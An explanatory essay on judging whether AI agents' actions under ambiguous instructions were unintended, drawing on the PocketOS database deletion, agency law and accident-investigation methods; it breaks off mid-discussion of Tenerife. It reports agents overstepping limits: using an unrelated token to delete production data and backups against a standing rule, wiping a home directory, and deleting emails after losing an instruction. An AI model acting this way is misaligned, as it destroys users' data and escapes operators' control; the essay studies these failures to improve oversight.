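# What counts as an unintended action when an AI agent's instructions were ambiguous

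## What agents are told, what is meant, and what goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or using accounts. In most agents, a language model proposes an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next one. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. When an agent does something its user did not want, the fault may lie with the agent, with wording that left the choice open, or with a person who set the task up wrongly. Where the fault lies determines what needs fixing and what should be counted in statistics on how often agents misbehave.

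### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, the commercial coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day, and nearly everything written about the incident since relies on his account.

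The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes its holder to act on a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent a single delete command. The volume held production data, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so the command deleted both in nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. Railway's chief executive later told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane.

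Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. He complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment. Crane's token gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab acknowledged that the process for creating it "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A token limited to staging would presumably have kept the command away from production. But the token types Abdelwahab lists restrict only where the holder can act, not which operations the holder can perform, so that part of Crane's complaint stands. Railway also conceded that deletions through its API took effect immediately, while those made through its dashboard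 could be undone for 48 hours. It has since added the same delay to the API.

Much less is known about the instruction. Crane did not quote his prompt. Abdelwahab wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and the agent's explanation, which Crane requested afterwards, is consistent with this. In it, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging, and that it had broken a standing rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a version-control system, so the rule does not literally cover deleting a storage volume, but most developers would see that the reason for the rule applies to both.

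The agent's explanation is weak evidence. Futurism observed that Crane's account relies heavily on it, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* pointed out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. An angry user who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology. The session log is a better source. Crane later showed the log, the project rules and the token on screen in an interview for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) appeared.

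One-line explanations of the PocketOS deletion fill gaps in the known facts in different ways. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, blamed the instruction because the user meant staging but the wording did not enforce that scope. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, wrote that the agent had reportedly been told not to touch production, though Crane's post mentions no such order. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* keeps closer to the known facts, describing a staging task, a broadly scoped token and a deletion, and qualifies its account with "reportedly".

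The first two of these cannot both be right, because the same prompt cannot have both stated a boundary and left it out. If the agent's explanation is accurate, none of the three causes fits well. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its error was a wrong assumption about how Railway's volumes work, which it could not have corrected by reading the task differently. The safest word for the case is "overreach", meaning action beyond the scope of the task, whether or not the agent knew it was exceeding that scope.

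### Unintended by whom

A principal is a party on whose behalf an agent acts. The three kinds are the user who gives the task, the operator who deploys the agent, and the developer who trained it. In the PocketOS case, the user was Crane's team and the developer was Anthropic. Cursor and PocketOS shared the operator's role, because Cursor supplied the product with its built-in instructions, while PocketOS wrote the project rules and kept the token where the agent could find it. Railway was not a principal, although its design affected the outcome.

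An agent does not work for a stranger whose web page or email it happens to read, even if the text contains perfectly clear commands. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in such material, a technique called prompt injection. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorted 199 agent incidents by root cause and attributed 82 of them (41%) to untrusted instructions.

When an agent has several principals, calling an action "unintended" requires naming the principal who did not want it. Suppose a user tells an agent to erase some customer records, but the operator has a rule that such records must be kept for seven years. If the agent erases them, the user intended the action but the operator did not. Whether an action counts as unintended also depends on the standard used to judge intent. A user who asks for a deletion and regrets it a week later has suffered a loss, but still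 intended the action when it happened. What a user privately meant may also differ from what a reasonable reader would have taken the words to mean.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who ran coding agents with per-command approvals switched off, in environments that also held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents each issued a command to delete a table on a production system. In an activity log, this looks a lot like PocketOS. But a review found that each table was a temporary one that the developer had recently created and meant to rebuild, and the reviewers judged both actions authorized and harmless. Their verdict depended on what the developer wanted, which a log of commands does not record. The case is an anonymized anecdote, so it is not evidence of how common such cases are.

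### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

The example from here on is the instruction "delete the old test database". It can leave the intended action unclear in several ways.

An ambiguous instruction has two or more definite readings that call for different actions. For example, "the old database" may mean the one that a newer database replaced or the one with the earliest creation date, and these may be different databases.

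An underspecified instruction leaves the action, its target or its scope open even when read in context. If a team has retired two test databases, an instruction to delete "the test database" may have only one meaning and still not establish which database to delete or whether to delete the backups too. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) say that ambiguity is a property of the language, while underspecification arises between the request and its context. The same request can therefore be underspecified in one workplace and complete in another where the server has only one test database.

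A word is vague when its meaning has no sharp boundary. For example, learning more about a database last used four months ago won't settle whether it is "old". Someone has to choose a cutoff, such as "untouched since January".

An agent can often resolve underspecification without bothering anyone, by listing the databases or reading the configuration files. Sometimes looking exposes a new gap in the instructions, as when the user remembers one test database and the list contains a second that a colleague made. The agent has then found a gap that the user is unaware of, and asking a question is far less trouble than deleting the wrong database.

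### One lost database, four causes

A user asks an agent to get rid of the old test database, and the agent deletes a database that turns out to be still needed. Here are four ways this could have happened.

In variant A, two databases fit the description and the agent picked one. In variant B, an operator had mislabeled a live database, so it appeared everywhere as the old test database. In variant C, the user had added the exact name of the target, but the agent typed a different name into the command. In variant D, the agent read a note saying the database was in use, but deleted it anyway.

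Variant A may be an honest misreading, meaning that the agent acted on a wrong but reasonable interpretation and did not ignore evidence against it. This description fits if the agent's search returned only one match. If the agent saw both names and took the first, it was guessing, and people could dispute whether that guess was reasonable, especially when the action cannot be undone.

Variant B is operator error, a mistake by the people who set up, configured or supervised the agent, even if they are also its users. A careful new employee would probably have deleted the same database. In variant C, the instruction was clear and the agent's plan may also have been right, but the agent made a mistake in carrying it out. That mistake is evidence that the agent is unreliable, but it doesn't show anything about the agent's aims.

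Only variant D raises a serious question of misalignment, meaning a fault in what the agent pursues or is willing to do, rather than in what it knows or can do. The note rules out an honest misreading, because it gave the agent evidence against deleting the database and the agent went ahead anyway. But the note does not quite prove misalignment. The agent may have treated it as out of date, perhaps because it was three years old, which would be poor judgement. If the agent believed the note but gave more weight to finishing the task, the fault lies in what it was willing to do.

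She and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly, to mean any departure of an agent's action from what the user intended. They exclude malicious behaviour so that they can study misunderstandings and unjustified assumptions, which they divide into three levels. The agent may choose the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong parameters, or commit to one interpretation of an underspecified request without asking. In one of their examples, a user tells the agent to request $30 from someone called Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30. Under this definition, variant C is a parameter-level misalignment and variant A is an interpretation-level one. Variant B also departs from the user's intention, but it fits none of the three levels because the tool was right and the label supported the choice of target. Readers who see a figure for "misaligned actions" therefore need to check which definition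 was used to count them.

### The facts that tell them apart

Since the outcome is the same in all four variants, the evidence that distinguishes them has to come from something other than the outcome. Leung and colleagues, who write about insurance claims for losses that AI systems cause, distinguish event reconstruction, which establishes what happened, from state reconstruction, which establishes what the system consisted of at the time: the active instructions, the retrieved context, the model and its configuration, the available tools and credentials, and the approvals. The loss of the database can be described in one line, and the variants differ in the state of the system when it happened.

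| Variant | Fact that identifies it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| A: two databases fit | How many matched before the deletion, and how many of them the agent had seen | An inventory from before the loss; the agent's search results |
| B: wrong label | Who applied the label and when, and whether the agent could have seen signs of live use | Configuration history; connection records |
| C: mistyped name | Whether the name in the command differs from the name in the instruction | The prompt, the agent's stated plan and the command, side by side |
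| D: note ignored | Whether the note was in front of the model when it issued the command | The full transcript, including any summarizing of earlier text |

A company that kept only the prompt and the command could recognize variant C, but it couldn't tell the other three apart. In each of those, a well-formed command run with a valid credential deleted the wrong database.

The last row of the table needs some care. A model acts on its context, the text available to it at that moment, and in long sessions the software often compresses earlier text to make room. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* includes an assistant built on OpenClaw, an agent program, whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant compressed its context, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. Anyone who read the whole transcript would see the instruction before the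 deletions and might well conclude that the agent had defied it, but by then the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. The case resembles variant D, but it was caused by how the system handles memory.

### Cases that combine two variants

Real incidents seldom match just one variant. The PocketOS incident partly resembles B, because a token's apparent purpose, managing domains, hid what it could do. It also partly resembles D, because the purpose of a standing rule weighed against the deletion. It differs from all four variants because no principal had asked for anything to be deleted.

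Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives two causes for a later case in its headline alone. The agent explained the loss by saying "Sorry, typo", which would be variant C. But it had also mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error, which is a mistake about the target. Both may be true, since the agent could have made a slip first and then misidentified the directory while cleaning up.

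An agent's permissions can also contribute to an unintended action. In July 2026, Antipov described in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame", as the AI reported its mistake) how Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov concluded that unrestricted rights have consequences. The agent's confusion led it to the wrong database, and its rights allowed it to destroy the data. If either had been absent, the data would have survived, so the loss had no single cause.

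For insurance, Leung and colleagues require only that the AI system's behaviour was a substantial factor in the loss, so a case stays in scope even if a human mistake also contributed. Counting incidents by cause is harder, because each incident is usually assigned only one. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, two labelers read a summary of each report and chose the root cause that fitted best. One of the researchers then checked 30 incidents drawn at random and agreed with the label every time. This is good evidence that the labels follow from the summaries, but it does not show how many of the 199 incidents had a second cause, because the labelers could record only one.

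## Whose reading of an ambiguous instruction counts

Two engineers can agree on every fact about a deleted database and still disagree about whether the instruction permitted the deletion, because they compare the action with different things. A literal reader compares it only with the words of the instruction. The user compares it with what they meant. An investigator may ask what a reasonable agent would have understood at the time, given the instruction and the other information it had. A security team will want to know whether someone with the authority to permit the deletion did so, which a working password does not prove. A company that trains models can also compare the action with its published rules on how those models should read instructions.

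The table applies these five standards to the four variants of the database example. "Within" means that the standard allows the deletion.

| Standard | A: two databases fit | B: wrong label | C: mistyped name | D: note ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal words | Within | Within by the label, outside by the facts | Outside | Within |
| What the user had in mind | Outside | Outside | Outside | Right target, wrong result |
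| Reasonable agent at the time | Within if the agent found one match, doubtful if it saw two | Within | Outside | Outside |
| Authorization | Within if the reading was reasonable | Within | Outside | Outside |
| Developer's rules | Outside if the agent saw two and did not ask | Within if the agent took care before an irreversible step | Outside | Outside |

In variant A, the instruction's wording fits both databases, so the deletion is consistent with a literal reading. But the user meant only one of them and lost the other, so the deletion was still unintended. Whether the agent was at fault depends on what it had seen.

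In Variant B, the live database matched the description only because an operator had mislabeled it, which makes the case difficult for the literal standard. A reasonable agent would have trusted the label. An operator is also a principal, so the label was part of what the agent's principals had told it, and the agent therefore had authority to make a deletion that nobody wanted.

All five standards put variant C outside the instruction. Nobody has to interpret anything to see that the command named a different database.

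In variant D, the user may have meant this database and not known that a colleague depended on it. In that case, the agent followed the order but defeated its purpose. Someone who considered only the words, or only which database the user meant, would clear the agent, but a reasonable agent would have stopped on reading the note.

The reasonable-agent and authorization standards lead to the same results throughout the table because this user had the right to order the removal of an old test database. The results differ when the user has no such right. For example, if a user orders the agent to erase customer records that an operator's rule protects, a reasonable agent would understand the order, but the user can't authorize the erasure.

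What the user had in mind is the right test of whether the user intended the action, but it is a poor way to judge the agent, which can learn this only through words and circumstances. Courts reached much the same view about human agents in the nineteenth century.

### A cargo of sugar and a sale of cloves

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, with the consent of both. The leading English case on unclear orders is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in April 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, had written to a firm in Mauritius asking it to ship him 500 tons of sugar, within a price limit that covered cost, freight and insurance. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm get a suitable vessel. The firm shipped about 400 tons, and Livingston refused to take them. His letter could be read as ordering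 a single cargo of roughly 500 tons, or as allowing the firm to fill the order in parts.

The Lords found for the firm and overturned the court below, which suggests that the letter was hard to read. Under Lord Chelmsford's rule, if an order can have two meanings and the agent acts on one of them in good faith, the principal cannot disown the act by saying he meant the other, of which the words were "equally capable". The reasoning is that Livingston should bear the loss because he could have written a clearer letter.

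The rule does not protect every agent who can think of a second meaning. In *Bertram v Godfray* (1830), an agent had agreed to sell stock when its price was 85 or over, but he waited for a better price. The Privy Council held that he had no discretion to wait once the price reached 85. The protection also depends on who wrote the unclear words. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a New York court remarked that the defendants would have escaped liability if a disputed phrase about discharging a ship's cargo had appeared in the plaintiff's letters of instruction to them. By that logic, an AI agent gets no protection from an ambiguity in its own summary of an earlier conversation.

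The wording of the rule has changed over the years. Lord Chelmsford's "equally capable" suggests two readings that are about equally good. The New York court asked only for a "permissible construction", which might cover a possible but much less likely reading. Lord Leggatt (2023) gave the modern English version in the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, writing that an agent who "honestly and reasonably understands" an instruction in a particular sense, and acts accordingly, is not in breach of contract. Under this version, how the agent arrived at its reading matters as well as the reading itself.

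Lord Leggatt took the requirement of reasonableness from the Court of Appeal's decision in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers of cloves from sellers in Singapore heard that the ship and its cargo were lost. They persuaded an Indian court to stop Punjab and Sind Bank from paying under its letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. European Asian Bank sued in England and asked for judgment without a full trial. Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that an agent can normally expect to act on instructions as given. But he said it "may well be right" for the agent to ask the principal for clarification first if the ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document" and there is time, especially given modern communications.

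This passage is weaker support for a duty to ask than some writers who cite it suggest. The judge said only that asking "may well be right", and only where the agent can see the ambiguity and has time to resolve it. The Supreme Court's endorsement in 2023 was also an aside, because Mrs Philipp's instructions to her bank were clear. Fraudsters had tricked her and her husband into sending £700,000 in two payments to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and the bank telephoned her before each payment to confirm that she wanted to make it. The court held that a bank must carry out a clear and authorized payment instruction promptly, without considering whether the payment is wise. The duty of care applies only where the instruction leaves the bank some latitude.

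### When something looks wrong with a clear order

Variant D combines a clear order with a reason to doubt it. An older case that Lord Leggatt discusses, *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), makes it less clear that *Philipp* favours the agent that obeyed. A customer sent his bank a telegram telling it not to pay a cheque, but he gave the wrong cheque number along with the right payee and amount, and the bank paid. The Court of Appeal thought the mismatch should have prompted the bank to check with him. The House of Lords disagreed about the facts and cleared the bank, but it did not cast doubt on the principle that a bank should take care over such things.

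An agent may therefore have to question an order that looks like a slip, but not one that merely looks unwise. The note in variant D is consistent with either. The user may not have known that anyone was using the database, or may have known and decided to switch it off anyway. In the second case, an agent that refused would be overruling a decision that was the user's to make. The agent can't tell from the note which is true, so the simplest remedy is to ask.

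English decisions about company officers who signed payment orders to steal from their own companies come closest to settling how strong a warning must be. In *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, Mr Justice Steyn held that a bank should hold back once it has reasonable grounds, though not necessarily proof, for believing that the order is an attempt at theft. The trial judge in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* had accepted that "mere suspicion or unease" falls short of this, and that a bank need not act as an amateur detective. The threshold carries over fairly well to careless deletions, though fraud is a different problem. A note that the database administrator wrote yesterday gives an agent reasonable grounds to hold back, while a three-year-old note from someone who has since left the company might amount only to unease.

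### What the Restatement means by authority

American law puts more weight on the agent's understanding. The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes the common law of agency, and courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Under section 2.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way. That belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning words or conduct that expressed the principal's wishes. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* prints in full, explains when an interpretation of those manifestations is reasonable.

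The test first looks to what the agent knows. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs, even if a stranger would read them differently. For example, if a team always calls its staging server "prod2" when instructing its agent, the agent knows that "prod2" means the staging server. If the agent doesn't know what the principal means, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context, given any circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal. A principal's private intention therefore counts to the extent that the agent knows of it. Because the test applies at the moment of action, it leaves no room for hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable after learning that it happened.

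Authority also extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In Open Casebook's example, someone who must drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. This part of the test fits the PocketOS case better than the rules on ambiguity do, because the question there is whether deleting a storage volume was incidental to repairing a credential. An engineer who had not checked what the volume contained could hardly have thought it was. Leaving a token where the agent could find it did not authorise the agent to use it either.

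One of the casebook's exercises shows how an authorized act can have an unauthorized effect. A photographer has authorized a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager understands that her authority goes no further. A publisher sends a cheque with a term printed on the back, under which anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. On the wording of section 2.02, the manager has no authority to give up the claims, even though endorsing cheques is her job. Agents that run commands often face the same problem. For example, a user who lets an agent delete a volume has not clearly agreed to lose the backups stored in it.

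Under Section 3.09, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". If the note in variant D appeared after the user gave the order, the agent's authority arguably ended when it read the note.

The law of agency also lets a principal ratify an unauthorized act, and then treats the act as if the agent had held authority all along. This rule is sensible for settling who owes what to whom, but less suited to incident statistics. It would remove an overreach from the record whenever the user turned out not to mind, even though the agent had behaved no better than one whose user objected.

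### Where an AI agent differs from a merchant's agent

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who have both agreed to it, and its section on capacity also refers to "any person". An AI agent does not consent to its role in any sense a court would recognize, and it has no money to pay damages. The courts in the old cases were deciding which of two parties bears a loss, while a developer investigating an incident wants to know what to repair. In *Ireland v Livingston*, the dispute ended once the Lords found the firm's reading acceptable, but a developer who finds a model's reading acceptable may still have good reason to train the next model to ask for clarification.

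Good faith is a bigger difficulty. The law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents, and courts can question them under oath about what they believed. With an AI agent, the dispute is often about whether it was honestly trying to serve the user, so an investigator who starts by assuming good faith is assuming what the investigation is meant to determine.

The "reasonable person in the agent's position" is also hard to define. A language model can list every database on a server and read the configuration files in seconds, so it has less excuse than a hurried human for not checking. But it may lack information that everyone in the office has, such as the fact that Maria's team still runs its monthly report from the old server. A fair standard would expect the model to search more than a new employee but to have less local knowledge than a long-serving one.

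The firm in Mauritius misread one letter, but a model that tends to take the first match will do so for a great many customers. A reading that is forgivable once becomes a defect when the model makes it habitually. An evaluator therefore has to judge the model's tendency as well as the single act, which the courts in these cases never had to do.

### Trying to help and misunderstanding

In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This definition, now known as intent alignment, depends on what the AI is trying to do, not on its knowledge, its skill or the outcome. An aligned assistant can therefore misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers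 oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to get what the user wanted.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to clarifying questions. An aligned AI decides whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to the user, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too, and fail to ask when it should have, but still be aligned. By this definition, variant A is an aligned mistake even if the agent saw both databases, as long as it honestly judged that the difference was not worth a question. If it saw that the difference mattered but guessed in order to finish sooner, it was no longer trying to do what the user wanted. Intent alignment is clearly defined, but it is hard to apply from a log because the deletion is identical in both cases.

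*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes a similar division. It sorts the risks of advanced AI into four kinds. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realizing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems when no one of them is at fault. Because misalignment requires the system to cause harm knowingly, variants A, B and C are mistakes, while variant D may be misalignment, depending on whether the agent believed the note was true.

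Christiano's definition depends on the wishes of the particular person the AI serves, while Shah and colleagues' depends on the developer's. If a user deliberately has an agent wipe a rival's files, the agent may be aligned with that user in Christiano's sense, but Shah and colleagues would classify the case as misuse. The difference seldom matters for an ordinary deletion, because the user and developer both want the agent to delete the right database.

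She and her colleagues use a broader definition of misalignment, which covers even a well-meant guess. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "handle" some requests, and the agent pays a set of overdue tickets. They think the agent should have listed the requests and asked what to do with them. Their formal test requires the context to support the proposed action as the only interpretation of what the user said. This makes sense for software that has to decide whether to let a command run, because at that point a motive is hard to check and an unsupported assumption is easier to find. But their test will classify as misaligned many actions that Christiano would call aligned.

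### What developers ask of their models

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), groups misunderstanding a task with being misled by a third party, for instance through instructions hidden in a website. Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes the files on a desktop when asked to clean it up. The Model Spec says the assistant should work out which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". A separate category covers execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. For these, the Model Spec recommends that the assistant limit side effects and be open about uncertainty. Variant A belongs under misunderstanding and variant C under execution.

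OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. When instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of those with higher authority. OpenAI's rules rank above the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's instructions generally rank above the user's, so a user's permission does not settle whether an action was within the rules.

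Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the model should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the goals and unstated standards behind them. If an operator gives conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. This differs from *Ireland v Livingston*, in which either fair reading was good enough. The constitution acknowledges that waiting for a person wastes time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it carries on with other work, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

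These rules are useful evidence of what a developer intended, but they have weaknesses as a standard. The company that wrote them has a stake in the judgement and can revise them at any time, so any judgement based on them needs to be dated. The same deletion could also comply with one company's rules and break another's. And when the rule is to ask "as appropriate", someone still has to decide what was appropriate, which means asking again what a reasonable agent would have done.

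### Should the agent have asked?

Critics of the reasonable-agent standard can argue that it excuses too much. The firm in Mauritius would have waited months for a reply from Liverpool in the 1860s, but an AI agent can ask the user at once, so a guess that was reasonable for the firm looks careless from the agent. On this view, an agent that sees two databases and deletes one without asking has no defence, even if it read the instruction in a natural way.

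The usual reply is that an agent that keeps asking is not much use. People delegate work so they don't have to think about it, and someone who has to approve every command will start approving them without reading them, or turn approvals off, as the three developers in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* had done.

Both sides are partly right, because whether the agent should ask depends on the expected loss from going ahead, which is the chance that its reading is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. The agent should ask when that expected loss is greater than the burden of asking. Suppose that a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If there is a 2% chance that the agent has the wrong database, and the mistake would destroy 40 hours of work, the expected loss is 48 minutes, and the agent should ask. If there is a 30% chance that the user would have preferred another file name, and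 renaming the file takes five minutes, the expected loss is a minute and a half, and the agent should go ahead. An agent that asked before each of 200 steps would take up more than six and a half hours of the user's time.

Courts of Livingston's day drew this kind of distinction. The captain of a merchant ship could arrange ordinary repairs and supplies on the owners' credit when the voyage required them. But he could sell the ship only in urgent necessity and when he had no feasible way to consult the owners, and much the same condition applied to pledging the cargo for a loan. This kind of reasonable-agent standard requires more consultation as the stakes rise and as asking gets easier, so it does not excuse guessing about a production database without asking. That answers most of the objection.

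Usefulness and caution also conflict less than the reply assumes. She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard, a program that checks whether the request, the tool documentation and the earlier steps support each proposed action, and that can block the action and ask the user. They compared it with the common method of asking a second language model whether the action looks acceptable. On WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, ProvenanceGuard intervened in 13.0% of the runs that completed their task successfully, compared with 31.2% for the common method. Its error rate on misaligned runs was also lower, at 18.7% compared with 32.4%. On their other test set, Agent-SafetyBench, the error rates on misaligned runs were 2.1% for ProvenanceGuard and 44.3% for the common method. Better-aimed checks thus reduced both kinds of failure, though ProvenanceGuard still interrupted about one in eight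 successful office tasks, which users may find too many.

An agent can also reduce L, the loss from a wrong guess, instead of asking. If it copies the database before deleting it, or renames it and deletes it a week later, a wrong guess takes only a few minutes to undo. When a step like this was available and easy, and the agent neither took it nor asked, the case that it acted reasonably is weak.

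The arithmetic fails when the agent has misjudged p. An agent that has noticed only one reading will put the chance of error near zero, so it won't ask. Robert Goff's remark does not cover this case either, because it concerns an ambiguity that is obvious from the instruction itself. In variant A, the wording gave no sign that two databases existed, and only a search could have shown it. An agent that stopped at the first match can't defend its choice by saying it found only one, because a full list would have taken it just another second.

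## How accident investigators assign error to people and instructions

Applying the reasonable-agent standard means working out what a competent agent would have done in the same position, usually after something has gone badly wrong. Investigators of air, rail and hospital accidents have had the same problem with human operators for decades. They have developed categories of error and a procedure for deciding when blame is fair. Psychologists have also tested how well people judge a decision once they know its outcome.

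### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by how they relate to the person's intention. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person does something else, such as pressing the wrong switch. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as placing slips and lapses "at the level of execution". In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually by someone who intends no harm, and it is called sabotage if the person does intend harm.

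These categories fit the database example fairly well. The mistyped name in variant C is a slip. Variant A is a mistake, because the agent deleted the database it meant to delete but had chosen the wrong one. The email assistant lost its instruction when the software compressed its context, which resembles a lapse in a person. Variant D could be a mistake or a violation, depending on whether the agent believed the note and whether any rule told it to stop.

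### A decision tree for blame

In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), Reason set out a decision tree for judging how much blame a person deserves. An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, and the investigator applies the tree to each one separately.

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
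2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or an unauthorized drug? If so, they are highly culpable, though less so if they took the drug to treat an illness.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the violation may be reckless. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
4. Would a comparable person have done the same? This is the substitution test. If the answer is no, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. An error with such a gap behind it is largely blameless, and one without may be negligent.
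5. Does a person who passed the substitution test have a history of unsafe acts? If so, they may need training or a different job, but they are still not to blame for this error.

Reason thought that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts belong in the blameless categories, though he based this figure on experience, not measurement.

One of Reason's examples is a misheard instruction. In 1975, an air traffic controller gave a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi the figure "seven five zero zero". The co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the airfield. The captain saw the ground when it was little more than 200 feet away and saved the aircraft. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorized drugs that caused drowsiness. Nothing was wrong with the instruction, and Reason's tree classifies the case at its second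 question, as substance abuse with mitigation.

### The substitution test

Reason took the substitution test from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone who does the same kind of work and has comparable qualifications and experience. The substitute sees events as the people involved saw them at the time, without knowing that an accident will follow. The investigator then asks whether the substitute would probably have acted differently. If not, Johnston argued, blaming the original person only hides faults in the system.

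A person can fail the test because of an error that the system induced. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster, and Reason thought a properly trained technician would not have made the error. But this technician was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason classed the error as system-induced.

Reason words the substitution test in three ways, which can give different results. Johnston's version concerns what a substitute would probably have done. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have made the same error. When he explains the tree, he asks whether some competent and well-motivated person could make the error, or ever has. Suppose a pilot made an error that 30 out of 100 comparable pilots would also have made. The pilot fails Johnston's version, because 70 would have acted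 differently, but passes the last one. He would probably pass the peer version too, since few honest pilots could be sure they would have avoided the error. An investigator who reports that someone "passed the substitution test" therefore needs to say which wording they used.

### "We're now at take-off"

An ambiguous preposition contributed to the deadliest accident in aviation history. On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport forced many flights to divert to Los Rodeos on Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so departing aircraft had to taxi along the runway. A KLM Boeing 747 taxied to the far end and turned round. A Pan Am 747 was following it down the runway in thick low cloud, looking for its exit, when the KLM aircraft began its take-off. The collision killed 583 people.

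A departing crew needs one clearance for its route and another to take off. The transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, shows how the two were confused. Half a minute before the KLM aircraft moved, its co-pilot pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain said he knew, and told him to ask. The co-pilot then told the tower that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their clearance, and the tower gave them only the route clearance.

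| Message | What the sender meant | How the other side took it |
|---|---|---|
| Tower: "cleared to the Papa beacon", with a right turn "after takeoff" | The route to fly once airborne | The KLM captain started his take-off, apparently believing he had permission |
| KLM: "we're now at take-off" | The aircraft was taking off | The tower thought it was in position and waiting |
| Tower: "Okay", then "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you" | Wait | The KLM crew heard the second part badly, through interference |
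| Pan Am: "we are still taxiing down the runway" | The runway is occupied | The KLM crew heard this badly too, because Pan Am and the tower spoke at once |

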